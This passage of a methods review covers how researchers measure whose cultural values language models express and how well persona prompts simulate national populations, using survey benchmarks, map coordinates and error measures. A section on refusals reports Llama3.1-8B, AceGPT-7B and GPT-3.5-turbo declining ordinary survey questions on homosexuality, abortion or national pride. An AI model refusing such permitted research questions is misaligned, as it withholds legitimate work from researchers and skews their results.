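| People per country | Correlation between two surveys (ρ) | Ceiling for a model (√ρ) | Model's correlation after correction (0.60 ÷ √ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
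| 30 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

With 1,000 people per country, 0.60 is well below the ceiling, so the model has clearly missed something. With 30, which is typical of the field experiments, 0.60 is close to the ceiling. The model would even agree with the survey better than a second survey of 30 people would. That isn't very impressive, since 30 people are a poor guide to a country.

Eriksson and colleagues corrected for sampling error in the survey and for inconsistency in the models' repeated answers. This raised the average correlations of four models only from 0.23–0.33 to 0.26–0.40, so noise explains little of their weak performance.

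The formula covers only sampling error. To include differences in fieldwork, a researcher can compare the European and World Values Surveys in the ten countries that both covered. The two surveys' dates nearly coincide in Russia and overlap closely in Germany, but in Czechia they are more than four years apart, long enough for opinions to change. In Armenia the dates are identical, so the researcher would be wise to check that the two samples are independent.

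Differences in wording lower agreement further. Falk and colleagues asked whether other people have only the best intentions, while the World Values Survey question is whether most people can be trusted. Across 60 countries, the two measures had a rank correlation of only 0.49. This shows how much a model's score on "trust" can depend on the choice of survey, though the figure is not a pure ceiling because the questions differ in meaning.

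The best benchmark for predictions about individuals is how often people repeat their own answers. Ziaei's most accurate model matched 53.1% of Americans' answers. That would be a good result if Americans asked again a week later gave the same answer 60% of the time, but a poor one if they did so 90% of the time. Boukes's *World Value Survey* describes a Dutch panel designed to compare the same people in 2012, 2020 and 2026, but many will really have changed their minds over such long gaps.

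The persona prompt also limits how accurately a model can predict individuals' answers. Country accounts for 7.0% to 13.5% of individual variation in the Global Preferences Survey, so a prediction based on country alone can correlate with individuals' scores at no more than the square root of those shares, or 0.26 to 0.37. A correlation of 0.3 might look very weak, even though the model would have used most of the information in the prompt.

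## Measuring whose values a model expresses by default

After choosing a benchmark, researchers can measure a model's default position, which is how it answers when the prompt names no population. This position is a baseline for judging whether a persona prompt changes the model's answers.

Atari and colleagues found GPT's answers closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and also measured how the resemblance fades with cultural distance. They collected 1,000 answers from GPT to each World Values Survey question and kept 262 variables. To measure GPT's similarity to each nation, they correlated its average answers with the nation's across all the variables. They then compared these similarities with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 nations. The correlation was −0.70, so the further a culture was from American culture, the less GPT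 resembled its people. Similarity correlated even more strongly (0.85) with the United Nations' Human Development Index, so GPT may resemble people in rich, well-educated countries in general rather than Americans in particular.

A task that did not ask for opinions gave a similar result. Atari and colleagues showed GPT sets of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and asked which two were most closely related. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair words for things in the same category (hair and beard), while people elsewhere more often pair words for things that go together in use (hair and shampoo). GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

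However, even the country whose answers are closest to a model's can still differ from it widely. In an analysis that reduced the survey answers to 20 dimensions, GPT was an outlier from all the human populations on two of them. Researchers therefore need to measure how close a model is to each country, as well as which country is closest, and two methods of doing this are common.

### Placing a model on the cultural map

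The first method uses a map of the world's societies by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), one axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. Ten survey questions determine a society's position. The table groups these questions as *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) does.

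| Question | Possible answers | Axis |
|---|---|---|
| How happy are you? | 1 to 4 | Survival / self-expression |
| Can most people be trusted? | Yes, or one must be careful | Survival / self-expression |
| Have you signed a petition? | Have done, might do, would never do | Survival / self-expression |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 1 to 10 | Survival / self-expression |
| Which national goals matter most? | Two of four | Survival / self-expression |
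| How important is God in your life? | 1 to 10 | Traditional / secular |
| Is abortion justifiable? | 1 to 10 | Traditional / secular |
| How proud are you of your nationality? | 1 to 4 | Traditional / secular |
| Would more respect for authority be good? | Good, don't mind, bad | Traditional / secular |
| Which qualities should children learn? | Up to five of eleven | Traditional / secular |

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, built their version of the map from 88 countries in four steps:

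1. They averaged each country's answers to each question and standardized the averages. For a country average r, the standardized value is z = (r − μ) / s, where μ is the mean of all the country averages and s is their standard deviation. This puts questions with 4 and 10 possible answers on the same scale.
2. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the ten z values that varies most between countries. This sum is the first component, PC1. The second, PC2, captures as much as possible of the remaining variation.
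3. They rescaled the components to match the published map: x = 1.81·PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61·PC2 − 0.01. Higher x means more self-expression, and higher y means more secular values.
4. They standardized each model's answers with the countries' μ and s, then applied the same weights and rescaling.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated homosexuality 10, "always justifiable", under every prompt tested. If the country averages had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.5 (round numbers for illustration), the standardised answer would be z = (10 − 5) / 2.5 = 2. The other nine answers are standardised in the same way. Working backwards from GPT-4o's published position gives weighted sums of about PC1 = 1.81 and PC2 = 0.12. The coordinates are then x = 1.81 × 1.81 + 0.38 = 3.66 and y = 1.61 × 0.12 − 0.01 = 0.18, which place GPT-4o far towards self-expression and near the middle of the other axis.

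Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) had earlier built the map differently in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, applying the analysis to individuals' answers and then averaging the scores by country. Their two components explained 39% of the variation, so two people or models at the same point can still disagree about a lot. Individuals also vary more than country averages, which changes the standardization, so distances on the two maps are probably not interchangeable.

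Tao and colleagues compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with 107 countries and territories. Their basic instruction was "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", and they gave every model except GPT-3 ten versions of it. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models consistently leaned towards self-expression, but their positions on the other axis varied, with no trend from older to newer models.

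The prompt asked for an average human being, so this is a factual error as well as a cultural bias. Finns are less than 0.1% of humanity, and their answers are far from typical.

Tao and colleagues also named a country in the prompt, asking the model to answer as a person "born in" and "living in" it. GPT-4o's average distance from the named country fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and it moved closer to 71% of the countries. Its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But its distance from Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94, and its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, so the close default match with Finland evidently did not mean that GPT-4o could describe Finns when asked to.

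### Comparing whole distributions of answers

The map uses a single answer or average for each question, so it doesn't show how much people disagree. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares whole distributions of answers instead. It uses 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international surveys, and records the probability that an Anthropic model gave to each answer option.

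Let p be the model's probabilities for the options, q the shares of people in a country who chose them, and m the average of the two, so m = (p + q) / 2. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ p·log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q·log₂(q/m), summed over the options.

The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the similarity score is one minus the distance. With base-2 logarithms, a score of 1 means the distributions are identical and 0 means they don't overlap. A country's overall score is its average score across all questions.

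One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans chose it. If we exclude people who gave no opinion, the model's distribution is p = (0.0135, 0.9865), the Americans' is q = (0.412, 0.588), and the average of the two is m = (0.213, 0.787). The two sums are 0.267 and 0.145, so the divergence is 0.206, the distance is 0.45 and the similarity is 0.55. The table adds two other countries.

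| Country | People choosing "a strong economy" | Distance from model | Similarity to model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Turkey | 48.67% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Russia | 83.08% | 0.78 | 0.22 |

The model's answers are closest to the Americans', but not very close. Americans and Russians score 0.63 by the same formula, so on this question Americans resemble Russians more than the model resembles Americans. The model gave nearly all its probability to one answer on a question that divides people in every country. A low score can therefore reflect too little variation in the model's answers as well as the wrong average, and the researcher has to look at the distributions to tell which.

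Across all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. This remained true when Durmus and colleagues asked the questions in Russian. Their main conclusions also held when they shuffled the answer options.

### How much the answers vary

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the map test with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Nine were small models that can run on a researcher's own computer, and the other three were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They kept the ten questions fixed and changed only the instruction before them. They used Tao and colleagues' ten versions of that instruction, each in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, for a total of 30 prompts. A friendly prompt might add "We'd love to hear what you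 think", and a combative one might demand a direct and decisive answer. They also repeated one neutral prompt ten times to measure random variation.

For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the ten repeated answers, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 prompts, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to the question. For GPT-4o on abortion, the ratio is (1.03 + 0.98) / 1.46 = 1.38. When the ratio is above 1, asking the question once cannot reliably distinguish the model from the average model.

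The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs, with a median of 0.87 and a maximum of 5.56. The questions on abortion and national goals were the least reliable. The ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o, two for GPT-4o-mini and none for one small Chinese model, so larger commercial models were not necessarily stable.

These figures somewhat overstate random noise. As Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge, independent sources of variation combine as √(σ_seed² + σ_prompt²), which is smaller than their sum. Using this formula would lower GPT-4o's ratio on abortion to 0.97 and leave a little under 40 pairs above 1. In other ways, the figures understate the variation. Claude's random variation is zero in the calculation only because Nguyen and Ahmad could not vary its random seed. They also asked every question in English and never changed the order of the answer options.

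Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 map units, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under neutral prompts. Mistral-7B moved the most, and the most stable model moved by at most 0.11.

Changes to the answer options can matter as much. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 questions from Durmus and colleagues' collection. They reversed the answer scale, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their human data. They also tested whether GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others. It ranked the countries when it had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when that option was available.

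Studies disagree about how much option order matters. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), reversing the order usually reversed the measured effect of changing a model's training text. But in *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian views, average scores with fixed answer options barely changed, and the models' scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93. The effect probably depends on the models and questions, so researchers have to test for it each time.

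Rewording a prompt may affect a model's decisions less than its stated values, but changing the format of the task may still alter those decisions. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording changed scores on a values questionnaire by 9.3% (the standard deviation divided by the mean) but changed choices in concrete scenarios by only 2.5%. Khan and colleagues found less stability when they asked models to judge job applicants' cover letters written to express different cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating shifted the preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1.

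The method of choosing words matters too. A program can draw each token at random from the model's probabilities (sampling) or always take the most probable one (greedy decoding). Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared four small models with the World Values Survey using the mean squared difference between answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the Mistral model reasoned before answering, its difference from Americans was 0.022 with sampling, about the same as the difference between some Western populations. With greedy decoding it was 0.188, much larger than the difference of 0.069 between Germans and Iranians.

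Libovický also checked whether answers to different questions correlate as they do in people. In many societies, for example, religious people are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. In the setting that brought Mistral closest to the American averages, its correlations differed more from Americans' than any two human populations' correlations differed from each other. A close match on separate questions may therefore hide combinations of opinions that few real people hold.

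### When models refuse to answer

Two of Nguyen and Ahmad's models have no position on the map because they refused to answer some of the questions. Meta's Llama3.1-8B did not rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts, and the Arabic-oriented AceGPT-7B did not answer the question about national pride. Societies differ greatly on homosexuality and abortion, and developers train assistants to be careful with such topics, so refusals remove some of the most informative answers.

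Counting refusals as identical answers would make a model that refuses to answer look perfectly stable. Replacing refusals with the scale's midpoint is little better, because it invents a moderate opinion. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also cause problems. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused the survey's original wording. The reworded question had the highest median noise ratio of the ten, at 1.45. The median fell to 0.95 when they restored the original wording.

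Refusals can also depend on the identity a model is asked to adopt. Tao and colleagues had to leave Libya out of GPT-3.5-turbo's results because the model would not answer the question about homosexuality as a Libyan. Leaving out countries for which a model refuses a question could make the model look better than it is.

### What survives the noise

All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were on the self-expression side of the map, with x-coordinates between 0.88 and 6.05. The earlier studies found a Western lean using different questions and measures, so this part of the finding is robust. It also does not depend on a neutral tone, because friendly and combative prompts on average moved models further towards self-expression and secular values.

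Exact positions are much less reliable. On the traditional-secular axis, the ten models ranged from −1.72 to 3.96, so they had no common position. Saying that a model "has Finnish values" because Finland is the nearest country overstates the measurement's precision.

The models can have the shared lean even when the noise-to-signal ratio is high, because the ratio's denominator is the spread between models. Suppose twelve models have average ratings of homosexuality between 8.5 and 9.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the noise in each model's answers is 0.6. The ratio is then 2, and a single answer is weak evidence of which model gave it. But a country with an average of 3 is about 6 points away from all of them, ten times the noise. To find out whose values the models express, it makes more sense to divide the noise by the standard deviation of the country averages.

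Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the lean less to the training data than to how researchers survey the models, using ten questions in English. That seems too strong, given that Durmus and colleagues used far more questions and found the same lean in Russian. Still, language could matter for other models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese-made models, but *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that two Chinese models questioned in Chinese were, taken together, close to Chinese values. The match came mainly from Qwen, while DeepSeek differed from expectations for Chinese culture on several dimensions. The lean is common, but a researcher should not assume it for every model in every language, and whether it comes from the training corpus is a separate question.

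### A minimum protocol

A fixed number of answers is more informative when the researcher spreads them over many prompts. With P prompts and R repeats of each, the standard error of the average answer is roughly

SE = √(σ_prompt² / P + σ_seed² / (P·R)).

For GPT-4o's answers on abortion, repeating one prompt 300 times gives a standard error of 0.98, because repetition doesn't reduce the error that comes from the prompt's wording. Repeating 30 different prompts ten times each also gives 300 answers, but lowers the standard error to 0.19. The formula for this error assumes that the prompts are a representative sample of the wordings the researcher cares about, so using only neutral prompts would hide the effect of tone.

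A reasonable minimum for measuring a default position is:

1. Choose the model version, questions, prompts, settings and measures before collecting answers, and publish the plan. Khan and colleagues recommend this because small changes in method make it easy to select a preferred result.
2. Use the survey's own wording for the main result. Write about 30 versions of the surrounding instruction in several tones, and test paraphrases of the question separately. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used 6 to 20 paraphrases per question and found that even capitalizing "God" sometimes changed the answers.
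3. Present the options in both orders and report the results separately before averaging them. A model that always picks the last of four options would otherwise appear to hold a moderate view. Also compare versions with and without a neutral or "don't know" option. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that automates many of these changes.
4. Use sampling, and repeat each prompt about ten times in each order. With 30 prompts and two orders, this gives 600 answers per question, or 6,000 for the ten questions of the map.
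5. Report refusals for every question and leave the model off the map if a question has no valid answers.
6. Report a range around each position, calculated by resampling whole prompts, since answers to the same prompt share the effect of its wording. When comparing two models or conditions, use a test that allows for rewording, such as the one in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026).
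7. Compare the noise with the spread between countries, and check the result with a second measure, such as Durmus and colleagues' similarity score.

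## Asking a model to speak for a named population

Tao and colleagues found that, for most countries, naming the country in the persona prompt brought GPT-4o closer to that country's position on the cultural map, but they tested one country at a time. Someone comparing countries, such as a charity deciding where a campaign is most needed, also needs to know whether the simulated differences between countries have the right size and direction.

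### Three measures of a simulated average

Researchers ask a model for the average answer in each of several societies and compare its estimates with survey averages. Three measures describe the match:

- **Error within a society** is the average absolute difference between the model's estimates and the survey averages over all the questions about that society.
- **The compression ratio** is the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies, divided by the standard deviation of the survey averages, for one question. A ratio below 1 means that the simulated societies are too similar, which researchers call compression.
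- **The cross-society correlation** is the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across societies, again for one question. It is high when the model gives high estimates for the societies that really score high, even if the differences are far too small.

In the invented survey below, people in three countries rated from 0 to 10 how acceptable it is to eat on a bus. There is only one question, so the error is an average over the countries.

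| | Country X | Country Y | Country Z | Error | Compression ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 6 | 7 | 8 | | | |
| Model A | 6.9 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Model B | 8 | 9 | 10 | 2.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Model C | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1.33 | 1 | −1 |

Model A has the smallest error and ranks the countries correctly, but anyone who relied on it would conclude that nationality hardly matters. Model B is the least accurate on individual countries but gets every difference between them exactly right. Model C has a smaller error than Model B, and its differences between countries are the right size but all in the wrong direction.

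### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Eriksson and colleagues calculated all three measures for everyday norms. Their human data came from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated how appropriate a behaviour is in a particular situation, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). The study combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios. The researchers then asked four models to estimate each society's average rating for each scenario. They repeated each request five times, making about 67,000 requests per model.

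| Model | Correlation across scenarios, within a society | Error within a society (points) | Compression ratio | Cross-society correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Within a society, the models were good at telling acceptable scenarios from unacceptable ones. A model can do well at this by learning that laughing suits a party better than a funeral, which is true almost everywhere. The models were much worse at telling societies apart. The differences they simulated between societies were 43% to 49% as large as the measured ones, and the cross-society correlation was below 0.30 for about half to two-thirds of the scenarios.

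The models' ratings varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much across scenarios as the survey's did, so a general avoidance of extreme numbers cannot explain the compression. The models exaggerated the difference between proper and improper acts but gave nearly the same ratings for every society. Sampling noise makes the surveyed societies look more different than they are, but correcting for it raised the compression ratios only to between 0.47 and 0.54. Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the smallest error but also, by a small margin, the weakest cross-society correlation, so choosing a model by its error alone would have brought no advantage in comparing societies.

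Eriksson and colleagues first noticed the compression in GPT-5. Before they queried the other three models, they registered a prediction that it would recur, and it did. It also persisted when they asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was in the named society, and when they used a scale from 0 to 100.

The survey's convenience samples, mostly of students, may explain some of the mismatch. Its national averages for three values, including belief in God, correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from nationally representative surveys. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students and compared its estimates with the students' own ratings, the cross-society correlation was still only 0.30.

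How well the models distinguished societies depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's average cross-society correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Participants had also said what someone who disapproved of each behaviour would object to. The more often they chose vulgarity, rather than inconsiderateness or a lack of sense, the better the models distinguished societies, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 15 behaviours. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences of this kind. This is plausible, because a travel guide may well warn visitors about kissing in public but is unlikely to mention where people frown on reading a newspaper. However, the explanation remains a guess, because there were only 15 behaviours and no access to the training text.

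### Are the models better at Western societies?

After subtracting each society's average offset, Eriksson and colleagues found that the models' errors were smaller for more developed societies, with correlations of −0.52 to −0.77 between error and the Human Development Index. The norms themselves may explain most of this pattern, even though it looks like evidence that the models have more information about rich societies. Ratings in more developed societies tend to be closer to the international average and to vary more between scenarios. A model that exaggerates the differences between scenarios and gives similar answers for every society can guess such norms more easily.

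When the researchers put both properties into a regression alongside development, the standardized coefficient for development shrank to between −0.17 and 0.15, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero for two of the four models. This does not rule out an effect of development, because development and how widely a society's ratings vary are too strongly correlated (0.71) for the regression to separate them cleanly.

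Another of their analyses measured how much of each society's departure from the average norms a model reproduced, where 1 would be all of it. Depending on the model, the regional averages were 0.18 to 0.29 for the West, 0.26 to 0.44 for Asia and 0.18 to 0.33 for Africa. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so Asia's higher averages may not reflect a real difference. But the models showed no sign of capturing what is distinctive about Western societies better than they did for other regions, even though their errors were smaller for the West.

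Prompting in the language of each society's questionnaire helped modestly. In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, it raised cross-society correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in the compression ratio. However, larger differences between societies are an improvement only if they match the real ones, and changing the language can by itself shift a model's answers. Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a clean check because participants in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Eriksson and colleagues regressed the simulated differences between the two countries on the measured ones. A slope of 1 would mean that the models fully recovered the measured differences. The slopes ran from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic, so the simulated differences were almost unrelated to the real ones.

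When no society was named, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by the United States. These default ratings were less similar to Americans' actual answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th closest among the 90 societies.

Asking models to answer for people at an earlier date also worked poorly. The researchers asked for the ratings people would have given twenty years before, then compared the changes the models estimated with the changes measured between two surveys. The correlations were 0.24 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6, but both fell to around zero when ten scenarios about listening to music on headphones were excluded. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation stayed clearly positive, at 0.35.

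### Moral values in 48 nations

Compressing the differences between societies preserves their order, but errors that go in different directions in different regions can reverse it. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) summarizes *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, a study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences that compared models with 90,802 people from 48 nations.

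According to Dolan, participants used a 1-to-5 scale to rate statements about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers adjusted the human data for each country's age and sex distribution. They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, ten times per question, how the average person in each country would answer. They ran similar tests with Llama and Gemini Pro.

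For each country, they combined the errors on the six values into one distance. If mₖ is the model's estimate for value k and hₖ the human average, the distance is

d = √Σ(mₖ − hₖ)², summed over the six values.

The distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Squaring removes the direction of an error, so the researchers also checked whether the estimates were too high or too low. The models overestimated overall moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The models also tended to overestimate care and authority in Western nations, and to underestimate equality and purity in most nations, especially less Westernized ones.

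Small errors of this kind can reverse a comparison between two populations. Suppose Nigerians score 0.4 points higher than Americans on some value, measured on a five-point scale. If a model's estimate is 0.2 points too high for Americans and 0.3 points too low for Nigerians, it will wrongly put Americans 0.1 points ahead.

Two further tests make it unlikely that the language or the questionnaire produced the pattern. Zewail and her co-authors collected answers in Arabic, Spanish, Urdu and other languages from another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, then put the questions to the models in those languages too. Even so, the models' estimates for people outside the West were too low. The other test used a different theory, Morality-as-Cooperation, which divides morality into seven cooperative strategies such as reciprocity and bravery. Compared with data from 63 countries,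 the models' answers again showed large errors for non-Western populations.

The main sample was online and probably more educated and globally connected than the populations it represents. Adjusting for age and sex does not correct this. The models are also several generations old. UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a map showing that GPT-4o, the newest of the three OpenAI models, was still more accurate for Western nations. Eriksson and colleagues used newer models but studied a different subject, so their results don't show whether the regional error in moral values has since shrunk.

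### How another study arrived at 0.90

*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) reports a much more favourable result for models from the same period. It tested 20 models on 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce, bribery and wife-beating are justifiable, across 55 countries. The prompt told the model to recall the country's norms, reason about them and give a score from −1 to 1. The correlation with the survey was 0.90 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.89 for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro. The average correlation across all models was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones.

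The 0.90 is a pooled correlation, not a correlation across societies. Mohammadi and colleagues calculated it from all 1,045 combinations of country and topic, so it depends on differences between topics as well as between countries.

The invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the three countries also rated stealing, with averages of 1, 2 and 3, and Model C estimated 3, 2 and 1. Model C now ranks the countries backwards on both questions, so its cross-society correlation is −1 each time. For the pooled correlation, we compare all six pairs of numbers with the overall average of 4.5:

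1. The average rating is 7 for eating on a bus and 2 for stealing, in both the survey and the model. These averages are each 2.5 away from 4.5, so they contribute 6 × 2.5² = 37.5 to the shared variation.
2. The reversed countries contribute −2 for each question, or −4 in total.
3. The total variation is 37.5 + 4 = 41.5 for the survey and the same for the model.
4. The pooled correlation is (37.5 − 4) / 41.5 = 0.81.

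Model C scores 0.81 because it rates stealing below eating on a bus, as people in all three countries do.

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, shows the same effect with real data from the European Social Survey. Wang had two small models answer 42 questions as respondents from 30 countries. For the better model, the pooled correlation was 0.82, but the median cross-society correlation was 0.44, and correlations for individual questions ranged from −0.82 to 0.82. Larger models might well do better, but pooling would inflate their scores in the same way.

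In Eriksson and colleagues' results, the closest equivalent to EvalMORAAL's 0.90 is the correlation within a society, which was 0.83 to 0.87, so on that comparison the two studies nearly agree. EvalMORAAL's regional averages probably mix topics and countries as well. If so, the 0.61 for non-Western countries does not mean that models rank those countries moderately well. The gap of 0.21 between the regions still suggests that even the broad ordering of topics is less accurate outside the West.

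A correlation also doesn't show whether a model's scores vary less than the survey's. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of much smaller models, found that the variance in moral scores was 0.075 in the World Values Survey but only 0.004 to 0.021 in the models. A high pooled correlation doesn't guarantee a small error either. The best group of models in EvalMORAAL had an average error of 0.37 on wife-beating, equivalent to about 1.7 points on the survey's 1-to-10 scale.

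The choice of topics also affects the results. The World Values Survey's moral questions include abortion, homosexuality and divorce, topics that people in many countries debate at length in print. If Eriksson and colleagues had tested GPT-5 only on kissing and flirting, they would have reported an average cross-society correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.27.

Results can vary within a subject as well. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, had four models answer a Eurobarometer survey about AI as respondents from across the European Union. Some models recovered meaningful differences between countries, but this also depended on which attitudes the questions covered. Attitudes towards specific uses of AI at work were particularly hard to reproduce. The models received profiles of real respondents, so they did not have to guess who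 lives in each country.

Omitting labels from the answer scale can reverse a model's ranking of countries. Most of Wang's prompts gave only a range of numbers, without saying what the ends meant. The model ranked countries backwards on 11 questions, and on 10 of them a higher number meant less of what the question asked about. The lowest correlation, −0.82, was on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. When Wang described the ends of the scale in words in a follow-up experiment, naming the country improved the ranking on 8 of 10 such questions. With numbers alone, naming the country had generally made the ranking worse. Some poor correlations therefore come from the prompt rather than from a lack of information about countries. Missing labels can't explain Eriksson and colleagues' weak correlations, because their prompt described both ends of the scale.

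### Comparing the model with a simple guess

A model's average error can sound small even when its estimates are no better than guesses. A survey in 125 countries asked people what share of their compatriots they believed would give money to fight climate change. In *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) asked four models to estimate the result for each country. Given only the country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 7.6 percentage points on average, but its estimates had a correlation of −0.11 with the survey results. Adding facts about age, education, religion, income and temperature left the correlation near zero.

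The estimates improved only when the prompt included the actual share of people in the country who were willing to give. With that and all the other information, Claude's error fell to 5.1 points and its correlation rose to 0.51. Guessing the international average of 41.3% for every country would have produced an error almost as low, at 5.4 points. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had higher correlations of 0.70 but errors of 13.6 and 14.9 points. Claude's estimates were squeezed towards the average, like Model A's in the invented table, while the other two models' errors were more like Model B's.

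Wang used a stronger comparison, estimating each country's answer by averaging the answers of its regional neighbours. These estimates had a median cross-society correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the model. Their median error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.056, compared with 0.180 for the model, and they were closer to the survey than the model was on 41 of the 42 questions.

A more detailed persona prompt did not close the gap. When Wang added the country's name to a prompt that gave only age, birth year and gender, the median correlation rose from −0.03 to 0.52. The country's name alone did just as well, and adding education, occupation and income made the ranking worse. The model evidently relied on a general assumption about each country, and details about the person did little to refine it.

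Averaging survey results from neighbouring countries is easy in Europe, where the same survey covers most countries. In regions that researchers rarely survey, there may be no results to average, and no data to show whether the model does any better than an average would.

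## Measuring whether simulated people differ as much as real ones

Even when a model gets a country's average right, its simulated people may agree with each other more than real people do. This can mislead researchers who use simulations to plan studies with real people. The number of participants needed to detect a given difference grows with the square of the standard deviation, so researchers relying on a simulation with half the real standard deviation would recruit a quarter of the people they need. In 2023, ChatGPT's simulated Americans varied too little and exaggerated partisan hostility. Researchers who used those simulated answers to plan a study of that hostility would have recruited about a tenth of the participants they needed.

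### Two measures of spread

Suppose five people rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable it is to avoid paying a bus fare, and three simulations imitate them:

| | Answers of the five people | Average | Spread retention | Wasserstein-1 distance | Average error per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1, 1, 2, 4, 7 | 3 | | | |
| Simulation A | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.28 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Simulation B | 4, 4, 5, 7, 10 | 6 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
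| Simulation C | 7, 4, 1, 1, 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3.6 |

Spread retention is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the real answers. The real answers differ from their average by −2, −2, −1, 1 and 4. The squares of these differences average 5.2, so the standard deviation is √5.2 ≈ 2.28. Simulation A's standard deviation is √0.4 ≈ 0.63, so its spread retention is 0.63 / 2.28 ≈ 0.28.

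The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that the simulated answers would have to move along the scale to reproduce the real distribution. With equal numbers of real and simulated people, we sort both sets of answers, pair the lowest with the lowest and so on, and average the differences. For Simulation A this gives (1 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 3) / 5 = 1.6. With unequal numbers, the formula for a scale of whole numbers is

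W₁ = Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|, summed over the points k of the scale,

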